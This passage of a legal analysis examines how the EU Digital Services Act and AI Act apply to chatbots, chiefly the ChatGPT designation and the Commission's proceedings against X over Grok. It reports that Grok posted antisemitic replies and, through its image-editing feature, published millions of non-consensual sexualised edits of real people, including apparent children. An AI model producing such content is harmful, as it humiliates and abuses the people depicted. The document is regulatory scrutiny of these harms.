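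The words "in any format" are the best support for this reading. They don't require a list of links, so a written answer based on web pages can be a result. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi made this argument six months earlier in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and added that people increasingly use chatbots in place of search engines. OpenAI would also find it awkward to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine because, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it has treated the service as subject to the general rules for search engines in its DSA transparency reports since 2024.

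One objection is that a search engine must be an intermediary service, whereas ChatGPT, like the built-in chatbots, writes its own answers. Schaal and his co-authors reply that ChatGPT stores users' feedback and is therefore a hosting service. This argument seems weak, because the dispute is about what ChatGPT sends to users, not what they send to it. Retrieval would be a better basis for calling it an intermediary, since a chatbot that fetches and cites web pages stands between readers and publishers.

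Another problem is that many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, such as when someone asks it to rewrite a cover letter or play a character. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* (2026) noted in February that the tool is not a search platform in the strict sense. Virkkunen was then aiming for a decision by the end of March, but the Commission took five months longer. No court had interpreted the definition for generative AI when Schaal and his co-authors wrote that same February.

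The label "hybrid" does not settle how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they see a case for treating the chat as a "related system" of the search engine. The argument over Meta AI and My AI depends on the same phrase, but those chatbots are additions to designated platforms, while ChatGPT's chat would be covered through its search function.

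PPC Land reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, which means until the end of December 2026. Some law firms give January 2027, probably because they are counting from the first day on which the duties apply in full. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gives the end of November, which does not fit a four-month period. Slaughter and May (2026) suggest that OpenAI may need to assess risks more continuously than older kinds of service do, because AI companies change their models and features so often.

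### Built-in assistants that search the web

The ChatGPT decision changes little for Copilot in Bing or AI Overviews in Google Search, which already belong to designated search engines, but it could matter much more for an assistant inside a messaging app. A service must disseminate information to the public to count as an online platform, but the definition of a search engine has no such condition, and a search result normally reaches one person. If Meta AI searches the web to answer a question in WhatsApp, the Commission could apply its ChatGPT reasoning and treat the assistant as a search engine in its own right, in which case the exclusion of private messaging would not matter.

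Before designating Meta AI, the Commission would have to establish that its search function reaches the threshold, and it has announced no such step. But providers of search engines must publish their user numbers every six months whatever their size, so if Meta AI counts as a search engine, Meta should already be publishing a figure for it. The user report on Meta's transparency page covers only its "online platforms".

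This route would still leave a gap where the evidence about minors is most troubling. A voter asking for a registration deadline or a patient asking about a drug is plainly searching for information, but a teenager in a romantic role-play is not, and the assistant can continue the role-play for hours without opening a web page. To cover these conversations, the Commission would again have to argue that the chat is a related system, this time of the assistant's own search engine.

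## 2024–2026: Grok on X, from antisemitic replies to formal proceedings

The dispute over private chats matters less for Grok, the chatbot on X, because much of its output there is public. Grok is also the only built-in chatbot over which the Commission has opened formal proceedings.

### How Grok works inside X

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and bought X in March 2025. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) describes two ways of using Grok on the platform. Users can tag the @grok account under a post, and it replies publicly like any other account. They can also open a private chat in a separate tab and post the results directly to X. xAI also offers Grok outside X, through its own website and app.

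X has built Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, according to the Commission's press release of 26 January 2026, republished by IT-Online. Users can generate text and images with it or ask it for context on a post. X had recently announced a switch to a Grok-based recommender system. With that switch, the same technology could both generate a post and help determine how many people see it.

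Grok's photo editing led to the most serious harm. A user could tag @grok under a photo and ask for a change, and the account would publish the altered picture without the consent of the person shown.

### The antisemitic replies of mid-2025

In mid-2025 the @grok account generated antisemitic content on X. The Commission asked about this content and other matters concerning Grok in a request for information on 19 September 2025. Its requests of March and May 2024 had dealt with generative AI in general rather than with what a particular chatbot had already written.

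A platform can suspend a user who posts antisemitic content, but suspending its own chatbot means switching off a feature. The better remedy is to change the model, its instructions or its filters, which requires the company to find out why the chatbot wrote antisemitic replies.

The Commission has not published X's reply. But the request shows that, three months before the scandal over sexualised images, X knew the regulator was concerned about Grok's public output. That makes it harder for X to argue that it could not have foreseen trouble from the same account.

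### Three million images in eleven days

The image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025. Users soon used Grok to edit photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised poses.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. It covers the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, when Grok made about 4.6 million images on X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH took a sample of 20,000 and classified 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI. Of these, 101 appeared to show children, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports. The CCDH then scaled both counts up to the full total:

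- All sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million
- Sexualised images appearing to show children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The estimate for children is based on only 101 images. If the sample was random and the classification correct, the sampling error is about 20% either way, giving a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The larger estimate has negligible sampling error, and its main uncertainty is what the CCDH counted as sexualised.

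The CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photos, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show adults who agreed to them, or people who do not exist. A more conservative count by The New York Times (2026) found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, at least 41% of the posts it reviewed. Both totals cover all of X, whereas the DSA concerns risks in the EU.

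The difference between 1.8 million and 3 million hardly matters to the Commission's case, since either number is far more than a handful of failures. The missing information on consent matters more for the images of adults, because their legality often depends on consent. Sexual abuse material showing children is illegal regardless.

### What X restricted

X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Journalists who asked about the problem at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. As the criticism grew, X admitted to "lapses in safeguards".

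On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, arguing that this would make abusers easier to hold to account. On 14 January it announced two further restrictions, which DW quotes:

- The @grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to paying users too.
- X would block the generation of such images, both through the account and in the Grok tab, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

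Neither measure covered the separate Grok app. That evening, reporters could still use a free account there to make revealing images of a person, according to Techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*, a repost of a news article. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the new block was not yet working on X either. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in X posts. The restrictions could only prevent new images, so X still had to find and delete existing ones.

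### The proceedings of 26 January 2026

Four weeks after the feature's launch, the Commission opened formal proceedings. As set out in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is investigating whether X:

- diligently assessed and mitigated the risks of building Grok into the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being
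- carried out an ad hoc risk assessment of Grok functions with a critical impact, and sent the report to the Commission, before deploying them

The Commission also extended the investigation it opened in December 2023 to cover all systemic risks from X's recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. X has little room to dispute that the law covers these systems, because Article 34 names them.

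The Commission wrote that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised". A company can usually defend a low risk rating as a reasonable forecast of harm that hasn't happened yet, but X would have to defend its forecast after Grok had generated millions of images. The images give the Commission good reason to ask what X had expected, though they don't prove that X's assessment was careless.

According to the press release, the suspected failures would breach Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2). The reference to Article 42(2) is probably a mistake, because that provision covers what platforms must publish about their content moderators, such as their number and language skills. Article 42(4) contains the duty to send risk assessment reports to the regulators and publish them.

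Article 42(4) requires a company to send the report "without undue delay upon completion" and does not mention the launch. X could therefore argue, as Meta could over Meta AI, that it finished the assessment in time and only sent the report later, but this defence would fail if X never made the assessment.

The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need for immediate action at the time because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. Those adjustments may also count against X, since the Commission can ask why X didn't block these edits before the launch if it could do so within about two weeks afterward.

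### What X's risk reports cover

None of X's three yearly risk reports under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an article on a forthcoming legal study. The first, *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), came out in September 2023, before the deployments that the Commission dates to 2024. That timing excuses the first omission, but not those in the reports of August 2024 and August 2025.

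In its August 2025 report, X (2025) treated generative AI as something that happens outside its platform. It wrote that new AI models had made illegal AI-generated content more likely, and that such content "may then be disseminated on our Platform". X applied its rules to this content regardless of how it was made. Its description of the platform's design listed features such as posts, Community Notes, Spaces and live video, but not Grok.

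X rated child sexual abuse material as a high risk before safeguards and a low risk after them, and put it in the lowest of its three priority tiers. It acknowledged that AI tools and deepfakes might increase the risk, but said that no particular incident had changed it over the past year.

X's method helps explain this result. X estimated the probability of a harm from its own enforcement over the previous year, and the harm's reach partly from the number of user reports. A feature that has not launched has produced no violations or reports, so it leaves both estimates unchanged. The method may work tolerably for a harm that continues from year to year, but it is a poor way to predict the harm a new image editor will cause.

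Several of X's safeguards have a similar weakness. X compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material and with intimate images that people have registered through the service StopNCII, but neither set includes an image that Grok has just made. X also described other scanning tools, but parts of the description are redacted, so outsiders cannot judge how well these tools would recognise new images.

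DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's first independent auditor, FTI Consulting, had earlier given negative opinions on X's compliance with the risk management rules in Articles 34 and 35. X then changed auditors. This is evidence about X's diligence in general, not about Grok in particular.

### The best case for X

X's replies to the Commission are not public, but its strongest argument is probably that its last report describes the service as it stood around 30 June 2025, six months before the image-editing feature launched. X also stated in that report that it evaluates features with a likely critical impact before deploying them, so an unpublished ad hoc assessment of Grok may exist. If X can produce one from before the launch, the Commission would have to argue that the assessment was inadequate rather than missing.

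The timing is only a partial excuse, because Grok had been generating images on X since well before the report, and for months it had reportedly offered paying users a "spicy mode" for sexually explicit images. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that the legal test is whether the risk was foreseeable, and non-consensual sexual imagery is a well-documented risk of generative AI. X itself had written in August 2025 that such tools could increase gender-based violence.

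X could also argue that it assessed the risk without naming Grok, because Article 34 requires an analysis of risks, not a list of products, and X's report covers illegal AI content from any source. But X can stop Grok from making an image, whereas it can only detect and remove an image made with another company's software once it reaches the platform. An assessment that ignores this difference leaves out prevention at the point of generation, which is the most effective safeguard.

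X's broadest defence is that Grok is neither part of its service nor a "related system", an argument open to any platform with a chatbot. Yaşar thinks Grok may well qualify, but concedes that the meaning of "related system" is uncertain. X could also argue that the model is a matter for the AI Act, which has its own risk rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

Vergnolle rejects this defence. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. X should have assessed it in either case. Of Grok's three variants, her conclusion seems right for the @grok account, which has no purpose without the posts it replies to. It also seems reasonable for the Grok tab, since users can post its output directly. The separate app is a harder case, and the Commission's investigation concerns only Grok's deployment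 in X.

X's January 2026 warning to users does not remove its duty to assess the risk, whoever counts as the image's author. If the person who types the prompt is responsible as if they had uploaded the image, then the image is ordinary illegal content from a user, and X must assess the risk of its spread. If X is responsible, the risk comes from its own system, and X must assess that too.

Finally, X could argue that Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures, not perfect ones, and that it restricted the feature within about two weeks. This is a fair defence of how X responded, but it does little to justify how X prepared. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, the Commission could argue that X relied on a chatbot with very little internal supervision.

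The public evidence better supports the claim that X assessed Grok's risks poorly than the claim that it skipped the ad hoc assessment. The second claim depends on documents that outsiders have not seen.

### What the Commission calls an inadequate assessment

Two recent cases indicate how much detail the Commission expects. In November 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect", in which the For You feed keeps recommending more of what a user watches, even when the videos are about sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers both risk assessment and mitigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm may lead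 users into such rabbit holes. TikTok disputes the findings.

On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk in its yearly reports, but in the Commission's view it had not properly assessed the risk's severity and probability, or the tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as advertisements with an AI-generated likeness of a public figure who appears to have profited from an investment (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also faulted Meta for failing to learn from experience, since the risk stayed largely the same over four yearly reports.

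In both cases, the Commission wants a company to explain how its service produces or spreads the harm, not just name it. X's 2025 report would do poorly by this standard because X named AI-generated abuse as a risk but didn't examine how a user could get an illegal image from Grok, how often the safeguards would fail, or how far a public reply could spread. The Commission could also ask what X had learned about its chatbot from the antisemitic replies of mid-2025.

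The comparison is limited because both sets of findings are provisional, and the companies can still reply. The findings also concern recommendations and advertising, which Article 34 mentions by name, so they do not help decide whether a chatbot is a related system.

### Where the case stands

As of 3 December 2026, just over ten months after opening the case, the Commission had announced no preliminary findings on Grok, no interim measures and no commitments from X. That is not unusually slow, since the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements. But it had promised to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority", and much of the evidence was public from the start.

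Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk rules at all. If it cannot enforce them against child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal content, she expects little from it on disinformation or addictive design. She also points to American pressure on the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government is already supporting X's court challenge to a €120 million fine on other matters.

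### The ban on nudification tools

The AI Act's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. It can cover a general-purpose tool such as Grok. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the provider's safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

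The ban avoids several difficulties of applying the DSA to a case like Grok. The regulator does not need to show that the chatbot is a related system, that the risk is systemic or that anyone published the image. The ban can also cover the separate Grok app, which X's January 2026 restrictions left out.

The AI Act's ban does not apply to what Grok did in December 2025 and January 2026, so the DSA case remains the Commission's way of dealing with those events. For adults, the ban covers only images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An edit that puts a real woman in a bikini, the example X gave in its announcement, may show neither. Such an image can still humiliate her, and if the platform produces thousands of them, the DSA's rules on gender-based violence and well-being may apply even if the ban does not.

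Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are the best answer when the EU has yet to enforce its existing rules. Her criticism is persuasive for images that Grok publishes on X, where the DSA already required an assessment and safeguards, but less so for standalone tools not built into a very large platform, because Articles 34 and 35 never applied to them.
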